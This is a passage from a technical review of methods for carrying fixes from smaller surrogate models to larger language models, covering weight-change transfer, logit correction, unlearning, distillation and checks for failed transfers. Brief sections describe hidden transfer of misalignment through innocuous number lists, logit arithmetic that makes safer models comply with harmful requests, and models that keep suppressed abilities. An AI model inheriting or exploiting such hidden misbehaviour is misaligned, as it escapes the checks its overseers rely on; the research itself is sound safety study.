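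In the example with two neurons, T_in would swap them and turn the change (−2, 0) into (0, −2), as required. In a wider original, the surrogate's first neuron might correspond to a combination of three neurons, (0.6, 0, 0.8). The change would then become (−1.2, 0, −1.6), which also has a length of 2.

Preserving lengths prevents a common failure in which ordinary regression on a small sample can greatly exaggerate directions where the activations hardly vary. With activations from one batch of 32 images, an unconstrained solution lowered the original's average accuracy from 58.8% to 42.4%, while THESEUS raised it to 64.6%. But when the original is narrower than the surrogate, no map can preserve every length, so THESEUS has to discard part of the change.

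Except in the last two rows, the originals here are larger than the surrogates. All the figures are averages over eight image datasets.

| Surrogate and original | Images used to fit the maps | Untouched original | After THESEUS | Direct fine-tuning | Share of the gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 to a wider version | 32 | 58.8% | 64.6% | 90.4% | 18% |
| ViT-B/16 to a wider version | 1,600 | 58.8% | 69.5% | 90.4% | 34% |
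| ViT-B/16 to the wider and deeper ViT-L/14 | 320 | 73.6% | 80.2% | 94.6% | 32% |
| ViT-B/16 to ViT-B/16 with other training | 1 per class | 60.3% | 71.4% | 92.3% | 35% |
| ViT-B/16 to ViT-B/16 with other training | 20 per class | 60.3% | 75.5% | 92.3% | 47% |

A random weight change sent through the same maps reached only 59.1% in the wider model, so the gains depend on what the surrogate learned. This is better evidence of transfer than the GradFix results, because THESEUS uses the labels only to choose the strength.

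The test with a deeper original needed an extra step because the surrogate, ViT-B/16, has 12 blocks and the original, ViT-L/14, has 24. Rinaldi and colleagues inserted a new block after each of the surrogate's blocks, with weights halfway between those of its neighbours. The stretched surrogate had a classification accuracy of only 8.5%, but the change computed from it still improved the original by 6.6 points.

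Between models of the same shape, THESEUS scored 71.4% on these eight datasets with one example per class, and GradFix scored 71.2%. With 20 examples per class, THESEUS led by 1.8 points. THESEUS is also easier to tune because its score depends less on the strength setting. At strengths of 1, 1.5 and 2, it scored 71.2%, 73.3% and 73.3%, while GradFix scored 54.5%, 44.6% and 36.1%. An engineer without labelled examples could therefore leave the strength at 1 and expect some benefit from THESEUS.

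The main language test carried a weight change from T5-3B to the smaller T5-Large. Rinaldi and colleagues transferred the change to the encoder, the part of the model that reads text, then froze the encoder and trained a simple classifier on its activations. With 20 batches of labelled text, average accuracy was 79.9% with the change and 57.9% without it. With 100 batches the difference shrank to 3.9 points, so the change helped most when labels were scarce.

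On these image tests, THESEUS recovers less than half of the gain from direct fine-tuning. But the carried-over change can also serve as a starting point for further training. In one comparison, a model that started from it took 50 training steps to reach the accuracy that an untouched model reached in 150. If the engineer has enough memory to train the original briefly, this may be a better use of the carried-over change than treating it as the finished repair.

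### Keeping edited facts outside the model

When the fix is a set of facts, an engineer can avoid translating weight changes. *MindBridge* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) stores the edited facts in a separate network that can attach to different language models. This network addresses the same problem as a surrogate, having to repeat a fix for each new release, but it is not a surrogate because it does not stand in for the model.

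The memory starts as BERT, an older language model. Li and colleagues train it on facts in three parts, such as "United States", "president" and the new name. This training doesn't involve the model that will use the facts. The memory learns to fill in a missing part of each fact, to produce a vector containing the new answer from the other two parts, and to tell edited facts from unedited ones.

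A small network, the *projector*, connects the memory to a language model, and only the projector is trained while the other two stay frozen. It converts the memory's vector into a form the language model can use, and the software places the result in front of the question. Training rewards the new answer for edited facts and penalises any change in the model's predictions for a sample of unedited ones. When a new version of the language model is released, only the projector needs retraining, but this requires the list of edited facts and the ability to compute gradients through the new model.

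Li and colleagues tested 10,000 edits at once on three models and two datasets. Counterfact is the harder of the two datasets because it replaces true facts with false ones to which the model initially assigns low probability.

| Model | Dataset | Edited facts answered correctly | Reworded questions answered correctly | Unrelated answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Counterfact | 95.6% | 81.1% | 38.2% |
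| GPT-2 XL | ZsRE | 78.1% | 68.2% | 85.7% |
| GPT-J (6B) | Counterfact | 94.6% | 82.6% | 93.6% |
| GPT-J (6B) | ZsRE | 99.1% | 83.7% | 95.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | Counterfact | 93.9% | 83.4% | 92.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | ZsRE | 99.0% | 85.5% | 92.7% |

After Llama 3 was edited on Counterfact with MEMIT, an established method that edits weights directly, the model answered 84.7% of the edited questions correctly but only 41.2% of the reworded ones, and 64.5% of its unrelated answers stayed the same. MindBridge did better on all three measures.

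The exception is GPT-2 XL on Counterfact, where about 62% of unrelated answers changed. The same kind of memory can therefore work well with one model and cause serious side effects in another, so an engineer has to test each attachment separately. Even Llama 3's side-effect rate of 8% would be high for a system that answers many questions unrelated to the edits. The rate could also be higher on other topics, because the unedited facts used in training came from the same datasets as the test questions. On a separate set of general language tests, however, MindBridge changed Llama 3's scores less than MEMIT did.

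Training the memory to recognise which facts it contains is important for limiting side effects. On GPT-J and Counterfact, a memory trained only to fill in missing parts left 41.2% of unrelated answers unchanged. Also training it to distinguish edited from unedited facts raised this to 88.4%.

MindBridge also handled 60,000 edits with little loss, but Li and colleagues tested it only on factual knowledge and on models of up to 8 billion parameters. An instruction such as "refuse requests like this one" has no subject, relation or answer, so an engineer could not store it in the memory in this form.

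### From skills and facts to behaviour

The experiments with offsite-tuning, LoRAM, GradFix and THESEUS mainly measure how well a model performs a task, and those with MindBridge test factual knowledge. They leave open whether a weight change that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests, or to stop flattering its users, would carry over as well. *PRISM* reduced unsafe tool calls with directions from smaller models, so weight changes could plausibly do something similar. But a weight change affects many layers at once, so more can go wrong.

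Recovering a high share of the gain would also be weaker evidence for a safety repair than for a skill. If direct fine-tuning stops 95% of harmful answers and a change carried over from the surrogate stops 76%, the change has recovered 80% of the gain, but the model gives almost five times as many harmful answers as it would after direct fine-tuning.

Side effects need separate tests too. The accuracy figures for GradFix and THESEUS measure performance on the task that the weight change was meant to improve. If a model became better at recognising traffic signs but worse at something else, those figures would show only the improvement. Rinaldi and colleagues warn that a transferred change can also include biases or harmful behaviour that the surrogate picked up during fine-tuning.

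LoRAM would allow a fairly direct test. An engineer could train one adapter on a pruned copy and another on the full model, using the same examples of requests to refuse. The engineer could then merge each adapter into its own copy of the original and compare how often the two models refuse harmful requests and how often they refuse similar-looking harmless ones. The same comparison would be harder with THESEUS, because a smaller model from the same family may not have the fault the engineer wants to remove.

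## Carrying the fix through the surrogate's outputs

Outputs are easier to match between models than weights or activations, because two language models with the same tokenizer score the same list of possible next tokens. An engineer can use the repaired surrogate's scores to correct the original's scores as the original generates text, or train the original on the repaired surrogate's answers.

### Correcting the original's scores

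Liu and colleagues call their logit correction *proxy-tuning*. A few months earlier, Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, had proposed the same rule under the name *emulated fine-tuning*. At every token, the corrected logits are

s_original + α (s_after − s_before)

where s_before and s_after are the small model's logits before and after its repair, and α sets the strength, normally 1. Suppose there are only two possible tokens.

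| | Logit of token 1 | Logit of token 2 | Probability of token 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 1 | 73% |
| Small model before the fix | 1.5 | 1 | 62% |
| Small model after the fix | 0.5 | 1 | 38% |
| Corrected original | 1 | 1 | 50% |

The fix lowered the small model's first logit by 1, so the original's first logit also falls by 1. With α = 2 it would fall by 2, and the probability of token 1 would be 27%.

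The same rule in terms of probabilities is

P_corrected ∝ P_original × (P_after / P_before)^α

Here the fix multiplied the small model's probability of token 1 by 0.61 and that of token 2 by 1.65. Multiplying the original's probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27 by these factors gives 0.44 for both tokens, or 50% each after rescaling. Where the fix doesn't change the small model's probabilities, both factors are 1 and the original's output stays the same.

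### Where the rule comes from

Mitchell and colleagues derive the rule from a common description of fine-tuning. Let r(x, y) be a reward for giving answer y to prompt x, and π₀ the model before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning looks for the model π that maximises

average reward − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

The KL divergence measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones, and β sets the penalty for moving them. The best solution is

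π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it doesn't affect which answers the reward favours. The log-probability ratio therefore encodes the reward. Mitchell and colleagues point out that anyone can compute this ratio for any fine-tuned model, however its developers trained it. They take the ratio from a small model and use it in the solution for a large one:

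π_large ∝ π₀_large × (π_small / π₀_small)

This step assumes that the small model learned the reward the engineer wants for the large one. A small model might learn to refuse every request that mentions explosives because it can't tell a bomb-maker from a mining student. The large model could tell them apart, but the correction would push it towards the same crude rule. The small model's ratio also has to be meaningful for text that the large model would write but the small one rarely would. Using the ratio at full strength assumes the same β for both models. If direct fine-tuning of the large model would use a different β, the right strength is α = β_small / β_large.

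The formula applies to whole answers, but the software has to choose one token at a time. Mitchell and colleagues therefore rescale the probabilities at each token, which is only an approximation when the models differ. Suppose an answer that begins with a certain token can end well or badly. The large model ends it badly 80% of the time, and the small model does so 50% of the time before the fix and 10% after. The fix multiplies the probability of a bad ending by 0.2 and of a good one by 1.8. Averaged over the large model's endings, the factor is

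0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 1.8 = 0.52

The exact formula would therefore cut the weight of the first token by nearly half, because the large model ends badly after that token more often than the small one does. The token-by-token rule corrects only the ending. If the large model also ended badly 50% of the time, the average factor would be 1 and the two rules would agree.

### What carries over

In the test closest to a repair, Liu and colleagues gave Llama 2 70B lists of hateful statements to complete, and 67.4% of its completions were toxic. With the correction from the 7B models, none were toxic, the same as for the directly tuned version. On questions that invite common misconceptions, the corrected model's answers were true 92.3% of the time, compared with 85.8% after direct tuning. However, the original model had not been trained to follow instructions. The experiment therefore shows that a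 correction can add good behaviour to an untuned model, which may be easier than removing bad behaviour from a finished assistant.

The correction seems to affect style and reasoning steps more than facts. It changed the most likely token at 14–25% of positions, mostly near the start of an answer. In arithmetic problems that the 13B model solved, it raised the probability of the chosen token by 0.131 on the left-hand side of equations, where the model sets up the calculation, and by 0.056 on the right-hand side.

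Mitchell and colleagues found a similar split in three model families. Applying a small model's correction to a large untuned model gave nearly 70% of the improvement in factual accuracy that a large fine-tuned model had over a small one. Fine-tuning at a larger scale improved helpfulness more, so a small surrogate may be a poor source for that part of a fix. GPT-4 judged both qualities. In a check of 100 answers, it agreed with human annotators only 61% of the time on whether an answer contained a factual error. The researchers examined 30 of the disagreements and sided with GPT-4 in 77% of them.

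The corrected original can also perform worse than the repaired surrogate. On one set of programming problems, Liu and colleagues' corrected 70B model scored 50.6%, while the small programming model scored 53.6% by itself.

The GPT-3.5 test better shows what is possible with a closed model. The correction raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on recent news questions only from 54.2% to 56.5%, while the small model's had risen from 28.4% to 37.2%. The small model had trained on articles retrieved for those questions, so an ordinary update would probably help less. Correcting free text requires software to choose a token, add it to the answer and request scores for the next one. The API could not continue a partly written answer, so the test used multiple-choice questions.

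Having a list of only five log-probabilities also limits the fix, which may need to promote a token that isn't on the list. In another of Liu and colleagues' tests, the small model had learned to put four hash symbols before its final answer. With full access to the logits, the corrected models used this format in more than 99.7% of their answers, while the original would hardly ever have used it.

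### Removing knowledge

*Offset Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) uses the same formula to make a model forget. Huang, Zhou and colleagues start with two identical small models, so the correction is zero at first. They then train one of them while it is attached to the original, until the combined output no longer contains the unwanted information. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, tune the small model separately. Training the combination requires the original's logits for every training example, but these need computing only once, in advance.

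In the test, the original had learned about 200 fictional authors through fine-tuning, and the aim was to make it forget 10 of them. Huang and colleagues adjusted each method until it forgot roughly as much as a model retrained without those 10. The table shows, on a scale from 0 to 100, how much of the correct answer's wording appeared in the model's answers. It covers two of the four unlearning algorithms they tried.

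| Method | 10 authors to forget | 190 other fictional authors | Real authors | World facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 95.6 | 96.3 | 85.2 | 87.7 |
| Retraining without the 10 | 38.9 | 95.8 | 89.5 | 85.5 |
| Gradient ascent, original's weights | 38.8 | 51.2 | 52.3 | 80.2 |
| Gradient ascent, logit correction | 38.6 | 41.0 | 75.0 | 82.1 |
| Relabelling, original's weights | 38.1 | 85.0 | 82.5 | 87.7 |
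| Relabelling, logit correction | 36.3 | 72.4 | 78.7 | 86.9 |

Relabelling trains the model to answer that it doesn't have the information. Huang and colleagues conclude that their method preserves other knowledge at least as well as direct fine-tuning. The correction scored higher in five of eight comparisons on real authors and world facts. But it scored lower with all four algorithms on the 190 other fictional authors, the knowledge most like what the model had to forget.

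After relabelling, the model also still assigned a high probability to the correct answers about the 10 authors it was meant to forget. On a separate measure of this probability, it scored 91.5 with the logit correction and 92.5 with direct fine-tuning, compared with 15.2 for the retrained model.

*Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) argues that offset unlearning can't avoid degraded text and lost knowledge because it uses the conventional training objective. Its own method instead trains an assistant model to memorise the data to be forgotten and forget the data to be kept, then subtracts the assistant's logits from the original model's, according to *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning. Training this way may be more stable because memorising a few texts has a natural end point, whereas a model can keep making them less likely without limit.

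### Teaching the surrogate the fault

In *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, Merchant and Levy (2025) use *divergence decoding* to remove knowledge from a larger model. They fine-tune one small model on the information to forget and another on information to keep. At each token, the method subtracts the "forget" model's logits from the "keep" model's, multiplies the difference by α, and adds the result to the larger model's logits. An alternative rule blocks the k tokens that the "forget" model favours most over the "keep" model.

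The researchers wanted to test investment strategies on past data, which is misleading if a language model already knows what happened next. They chose 41 company takeovers that the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 remembered and the 4-billion-parameter version mostly did not, because fine-tuning the small model on a deal it already knew would change its logits less. They then asked the large model which companies a buyer might consider acquiring the following year. Both rules significantly reduced how often it named the real target. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam, fell from 77.9% to 77.6% with the first rule and to 75.1% with the second, which blocked 250 tokens at a time.

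The small models can be as simple as trigram models, which predict a word from counts of three-word sequences. Merchant and Levy used these on a benchmark for forgetting news articles. The trigram models were better than small neural models at stopping the original from reproducing articles word for word, but slightly worse at removing the facts. They did best on questions whose wording resembled the articles.

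The method is sensitive to the format of an answer. Suppose the large model begins a list with "1." and is about to name a company, while the small models predict a stock symbol there. The difference between their logits then carries little information about the company's name and may disturb the output at random. Merchant and Levy had to train the small models on question-and-answer examples written by the large model to reduce this problem.

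### Small models with a different tokenizer

The basic rule requires the models to share a list of tokens, which excludes many pairs from different developers. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* avoids this by making every model predict the next byte, the unit in which computers store text. Suppose the text so far ends in "hypot". A model might continue with a token for "hypothesis" or one for "hypotenuse", or it might have split the word into smaller tokens. For each model, the software finds all the valid token sequences that match the text and adds up the probabilities of those with the same next byte. It can then apply the usual correction to the byte probabilities.

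The original was Llama 3.1 8B, and the correction came from the ordinary and instruction-tuned versions of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2.

| Test | Original | Small tuned model | Corrected original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic word problems (GSM8K) | 55.3% | 51.9% | 76.6% |
| MMLU | 27.8% | 35.2% | 59.5% |

The corrected model beats both other models by a wide margin. But MMLU questions have four options, so the original model's 27.8% is close to the 25% expected from guessing. The original probably failed to answer in the required way, and much of the gain may come from learning to do so.

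Working in bytes makes generating text slower. An English token averages about 4.5 characters, so the models have to make several predictions per token instead of one. The software also needs probabilities for far more than the five most likely tokens.

### Training with few calls to the original

Training the small model as part of the combination, as Huang and colleagues do, can be expensive when the original is behind a paid API. In *Advanced Black-Box Tuning of Large Language Models with Limited API Calls*, Xie, Wan and colleagues (2025) use a second surrogate to reduce the number of calls. They query the original on about 1% of the training inputs, chosen to differ from one another. They then fit a Gaussian process, which predicts the original's logits on other inputs and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. During training, they use these predictions and call the original only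 when the uncertainty is high.

The table gives average accuracy over 11 datasets, mostly classification and multiple-choice questions. The small models were Llama 2 7B, an earlier Mistral 7B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill 14B.

| Original | Untouched | Small model fine-tuned, used alone | Proxy-tuning | Xie and colleagues' method | Direct fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 55.9% | 85.3% | 84.9% | 86.9% | 88.6% |
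| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 77.2% | 87.5% | 81.9% | 87.2% | 90.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 84.9% | 90.8% | 84.0% | 92.1% | 92.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B | 79.3% | 90.8% | 87.5% | 92.5% | 94.1% |

The method was about as accurate as one that queries the original model for every example, and it made only 1.4–1.6% as many training calls. It also did much better than ordinary proxy-tuning, which slightly harmed Qwen. Training the small model separately can therefore produce a correction that doesn't suit the original.

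The third column weakens the case for using the original at all. The fine-tuned small model came within 1.7 points of Xie and colleagues' method every time, and on Mistral it was slightly better. On one dataset the method also remained accurate after only two calls to the original. Xie and colleagues take this to mean that even a very rough approximation provides a useful signal, but it could equally mean that the original contributes little on such tasks.

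The savings apply only to training. Once the system is in use, every input still needs the original's logits.

### Running costs

Generating each token requires running the original once and the small model twice. Liu and colleagues measured a slowdown of about 2.4 times for a 13B original and 1.5 times for a 70B one when the models ran one after another. Running them in parallel nearly removed the slowdown but required three GPUs instead of one.

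Mitchell and colleagues reduced the delay with *speculative decoding*. The repaired small model writes a short block of tokens, the other two models check the whole block at once, and the software keeps the tokens up to the first disagreement. The text is the same as the slow version's. With a 70B original and 7B small models, this raised the speed from 6.1 to 15.1 tokens a second on one set of questions. A fine-tuned 70B model without the technique ran at 9.3 tokens a second.

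Merchant and Levy estimate when the extra running cost exceeds the saving in training. Let N and n be the numbers of parameters in the large and small models, d_f and d_r the numbers of tokens to forget and to keep, and e_N and e_n how many times each kind of model goes through its data. They compare divergence decoding with plain gradient ascent on the large model, assuming that both work equally well. Divergence decoding becomes the more expensive option after

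3N e_N d_f / (2n) − 3e_n (d_r + d_f) / 2

tokens of use. With a 27B original, 4B small models, a million tokens of each kind and three passes through the data, this is about 21 million tokens. A researcher running a few experiments might never reach that figure, but a popular chatbot would pass it quickly.

Training time can be a stronger reason to use a small model. Liu and colleagues needed about 15 times as long to train a LoRA adapter on Llama 2 70B as to fine-tune every weight of the 7B model. But the adapter scored higher than proxy-tuning, with 63.0% against 53.9% on arithmetic problems and 75.3% against 62.7% on trivia questions.

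### The original stays unrepaired

Logit correction doesn't change the original's weights, so the fix is easy to withdraw or adjust. Mitchell and colleagues, for example, mixed corrections from a model tuned for helpfulness and one tuned for harmlessness, and could change the balance without further training. But anyone who runs the original without the small models gets the old behaviour back.

Leaving the original's weights unchanged matters most for unlearning. Huang and colleagues say their method has a privacy advantage because it keeps no list of sensitive data for use at run time. But the sensitive data still influences the original's weights, so the method may not satisfy someone who has asked for their data to be erased. It can only control what the system outputs, and only if the owner keeps the weights private and always applies the correction.

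The arithmetic can also make a model less safe. Huang and colleagues mention research that uses the logits of unsafe models to make safer ones comply with harmful requests.

### Training the original on the surrogate's answers

To put the fix into the original's weights, an engineer can have the repaired surrogate answer many prompts and fine-tune the original on the answers. This is distillation from a small teacher into a larger student. The original may also copy the surrogate's mistakes and lose some of its own ability.

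Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI studied this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model on those labels. Their measure was

gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

where the ceiling is the larger model's accuracy after training on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap. A student that copied its teacher perfectly would score zero.

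Plain fine-tuning of GPT-4 on answers from a GPT-2-level teacher typically recovered about half of the gap on language tasks. Adding a term that rewarded the student for confidence in its own answers, even when they differed from the teacher's, raised this to nearly 80%. Plain fine-tuning recovered only about a tenth of the gap in predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, a task closer to many repairs of a model's behaviour. Larger students copied fewer of their teacher's errors, but students could start to imitate those errors if training went on too long.

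Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur give a partial explanation in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024). For predicting numbers with squared error, they prove that

student's error ≤ teacher's error − disagreement between student and teacher

provided that the student finds the closest fit to the teacher within a convex set of functions that includes the correct one. If the teacher's error is 0.10 and the student's predictions still differ from the teacher's by 0.04 after training, the student's error is at most 0.06. The student improves on its teacher because it can't reproduce all the mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found a matching pattern in language models in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, with larger gains when teacher and student had less similar errors to begin with.

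These results are only partly encouraging for repair. In the experiments by Burns and colleagues, the student improved by relying on its own knowledge where the teacher was wrong. In a repair, the original is wrong on the inputs that matter, and the engineer wants it to follow the surrogate there. An original that relies on its own knowledge could avoid the surrogate's errors but also keep the fault. Rewarding the original for confidence in its own answers would be especially risky if it is confidently wrong. One option is to use the surrogate's answers only for inputs the fix should affect and the original's own answers for everything else.

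### Traits that travel in unrelated answers

A student can also pick up traits that do not appear in its teacher's answers. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed any output that wasn't a plain list, then fine-tuned the original model on the rest. After this training, the model named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from about 12%. In another test, the teacher had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code. The researchers removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, but students trained on the remaining numbers still gave misaligned answers to nearly 10% of open-ended questions, compared with none for the model they started from.

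The effect largely disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. The reason is easiest to see for one small training step. Suppose teacher and student start with the same weights, and the teacher's weights then change by Δ. If J describes how small weight changes affect the outputs on some set of prompts, the teacher's outputs there change by about JΔ. A training step that reduces the squared difference between the two models' outputs moves the student's weights by

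η JᵀJΔ

where η is the step size. Multiplying this by Δ gives η‖JΔ‖², which can't be negative. The student's weights therefore never move away from the teacher's, whatever the prompts are about, and they normally move closer. Since the same weights also affect other prompts, the student can acquire the teacher's other traits. With different starting weights, the teacher's outputs no longer differ from the student's by JΔ, and the argument fails.

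The risk of hidden transfer therefore depends on the choice of surrogate. A smaller sibling has different weights from the original, so hidden transfer is less likely. A pruned or 4-bit copy starts with nearly the same weights, so the risk is probably higher, although Cloud and colleagues did not test compressed copies. For example, if repairing such a copy also made it more flattering, training the original on the copy's answers to chemistry questions might make the original more flattering too. Deleting every flattering answer from the training data might not prevent this.

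### When this still saves work

Fine-tuning the original takes about the same computation whether the answers come from a surrogate or from people. If the engineer repaired the surrogate with good examples and can train the original, the simplest option is to train the original on those examples directly. Passing them through a weaker model mainly adds errors.

The surrogate's answers are more useful when no such examples exist. An engineer may have repaired the surrogate by editing a rule, switching off a component or trying hundreds of training settings that would have taken too much compute on the original. The repaired surrogate's answers then serve as training data for the original. Datamodel matching similarly trains the original on predicted outputs because obtaining the real ones would require a full retraining.

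Labelling can also be the main expense. If experts can label only 500 cases, a surrogate repaired with those labels could label another 50,000. This is worthwhile only if the original does better when trained on the 50,000 imperfect labels than on the 500 good ones. A large model may need few examples, so 500 could be enough. The route also works when a company offers fine-tuning of a closed model but accepts only text, since the engineer needs neither logits nor weights.

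Finally, an engineer could combine the two approaches by generating answers from the original with the logit correction applied, then fine-tuning the original on those answers. The answers would reflect both the original's knowledge and the small model's fix. If the training succeeds, the original can be used without running the small models at every token.

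## Checking the repaired original and recognising failed transfers

A fix can work in the surrogate and still fail in the original. For example, a repaired surrogate may stop giving out customers' addresses, but the original may keep doing so after the engineer carries the fix back. The surrogate may never have matched the original on such requests, the fix may have changed the wrong part of the original, or the original may have changed since the engineer built the surrogate. These problems have different remedies, so it helps to know which one occurred.

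### Surrogates that match only on familiar inputs

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on strings of nested brackets such as "([])", with 20 bracket types and up to 10 levels of nesting. To choose the right closing bracket, the model has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. One attention head does this by comparing a vector for the current token, the *query*, with a vector for each earlier token, the *key*.

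The researchers simplified this head in three ways. They kept only the few directions in which the keys and queries varied most, replaced each key and query with the nearest of a small set of typical vectors, or made the head attend only to its best match.

With four directions left, the simplified model made the same predictions as the original nearly 100% of the time on bracket patterns from the training data. On new patterns, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. The version that attended only to the best match was faithful to the original on new patterns but not on strings with deeper nesting than in training, where the original got about 75% of the brackets right and this version got slightly more.

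Either error could mislead an engineer who is repairing the model. The first surrogate makes mistakes that the original doesn't, so the engineer might try to fix a fault that isn't there. The second understates a real weakness in the original.

Friedman and colleagues found a similar problem in larger models trained on Java code. For names that had appeared earlier in the code, simplifying one head left 75% of the original's correct predictions unchanged in Java, but as few as 61% in programming languages the model had never seen. The gap was smaller for spaces and keywords, and it disappeared for Java code with deeper nesting. Good results on one kind of new input therefore don't guarantee good results on another.

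The simplification probably keeps features that vary a lot in the data used to fit it and loses weaker ones. In the bracket model, it captured whether the nesting depth was odd or even but lost finer distinctions between depths. Fitting it on more varied inputs might help, although an important feature can still vary too little to be kept. These were small models, and the researchers simplified one head at a time without attempting any repairs.

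With this failure, fidelity drops on inputs that differ systematically from those used to build the surrogate. A random test sample won't reveal the drop, because it contains the same kinds of input as the rest of the data. The engineer should hold back whole categories, such as a language or a type of customer, and measure fidelity on each. Even then, high agreement on answers isn't enough, because attribution fidelity can be much lower.

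### Surrogates without the fault

A surrogate can also give the same answers as the original when both have a hidden fault, or when only the original does. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* shows how the second case could arise. The researchers used existing unlearning methods to suppress a small model's ability in Korean, then trained a new, randomly initialised model to reproduce the first model's outputs.

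Neither model could handle Korean well, but the new one was much slower to relearn it from Korean text. The researchers got similar results when they suppressed multiplication and division but kept addition and subtraction.

This is useful for removing an ability but a problem for building a surrogate. Suppose a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a weapon unless someone tricks it. A surrogate distilled from the chatbot's ordinary answers also refuses, but it may never have learned how to make the weapon, so it could pass every test before the engineer has fixed anything. This is an inference from the experiments, which did not involve repairs.

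A surrogate that starts from the original's weights is more likely to keep hidden abilities. The researchers tested points between a full copy and a fresh start by mixing noise N into the suppressed model's weights θ,

(1 − α)θ + αβN

and then distilling the suppressed model's outputs into the damaged copy. With α = 0 the copy keeps all its weights, and β sets the size of the noise. Larger values of α made relearning slower but required more training to restore the useful abilities. For Korean, α = 0.2 already made a noticeable difference, while arithmetic needed about 0.55. A lightly pruned or 4-bit copy is probably closer to the undamaged end, although compression changes weights in a different way from noise.

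The clearest sign of this failure is a surrogate that almost never misbehaves before the fix. The engineer should therefore first run the same fault-triggering inputs, including attempts to trick the models, through both models. To look for a hidden ability, the engineer can fine-tune a copy of each model on a few examples of the fault and compare how fast the fault appears. The researchers tried several learning rates and used the result with the strongest recovery of the fault, since one badly chosen rate could make a model look safe.

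If the surrogate lacks the fault, the engineer could train it to misbehave in the same way. But the trained fault might have a different cause from the original model's fault, so the fix might not carry over.

### The right explanation but the wrong place to edit

An engineer who uses a surrogate to find which parts of a model matter for a behaviour will usually edit those parts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this reasoning on 652 facts known to GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters. They located each fact by *causal tracing*, which works as follows:

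1. Run the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and record its activations. The probability of "Seattle" is 0.923.
2. Add noise to the words "Space Needle" so that the model can't recognise them. The probability falls to 0.001.
3. Run the noisy prompt again, but restore the original activations at one token in a few neighbouring layers.
4. Measure how much of the lost probability returns. If it rises to 0.5, for example, restoring those layers recovers about 54% of the loss.

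The researchers then used ROME to replace each fact with a false one, editing a different layer each time. If tracing shows where to edit, the edits should work best in the layers with large tracing effects. But the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

One weakness of those figures is that ROME achieved more than 96% of the maximum possible change, on average, at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. However, the result also held for other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. In these tests, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

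Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, so an edit in one can override information from another. Tracing may correctly show where the information is during a run without showing the best place to change it.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, asked whether a successful edit shows that the engineer found the right place in the model to edit. They used a 7-billion-parameter model with 1,024 attention heads and chose the 16 whose activations best separated true answers from false ones. Adding a simple steering direction at these heads made the model more truthful, while steering 16 random heads the same way often had no noticeable effect.

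Training the edits instead of using simple averages largely removed the difference between random and chosen heads. Edits at random heads were then often as good as edits at the chosen heads, and nearly as good as fine-tuning across all heads. Of 24 heads picked at random, 5 were each enough alone. The random heads had looked worse at first because the edits there were poor.

If a repair at the location found through the surrogate works no better than one at a random location, an engineer can still use it, but its success is not evidence that the surrogate helped. This comparison is fair only if both locations get the same amount of tuning.

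Location may matter more when the repair has to withstand rewording or retraining. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) edited facts, such as which sport an athlete plays, in three language models. They compared edits to the parts that tracing methods had marked against edits to the layers that appeared to look up the fact. For the sports facts, they found these layers by training probes on the activations to see where the athlete's sport first became easy to read.

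Edits guided by tracing were often no better than updating the whole model, which supports Hase and colleagues. The researchers compared edits to the lookup layers with whole-model updates and with edits to randomly chosen components. The lookup-layer edits held up better on multiple-choice questions. The old facts were also harder to recover when the researchers retrained the model on half of the edited facts and tested it on the other half. The lookup layers may therefore be a good place to edit even if an ordinary test shows no advantage.

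How closely tracing results match editing success also varies between models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied two models that fill in missing tokens instead of writing from left to right. The correlation across layers between tracing results and editing success was 0.98 in LLaDA and 0.33 in Dream.

One warning sign is that tracing gives a different location when the engineer rewords a prompt. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris to layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the wording. This result comes from only a few prompts, but the check is easy to repeat.

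*Predictive Memory Localization* (2026) compared ways of predicting what an intervention would do at different strengths. The response to a weak intervention was the best guide to the effects of stronger ones, and information about location added little. Across three models, predictions for new facts scored 0.801 to 0.828 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An engineer could therefore try a weak edit at several places in the original model before choosing one.

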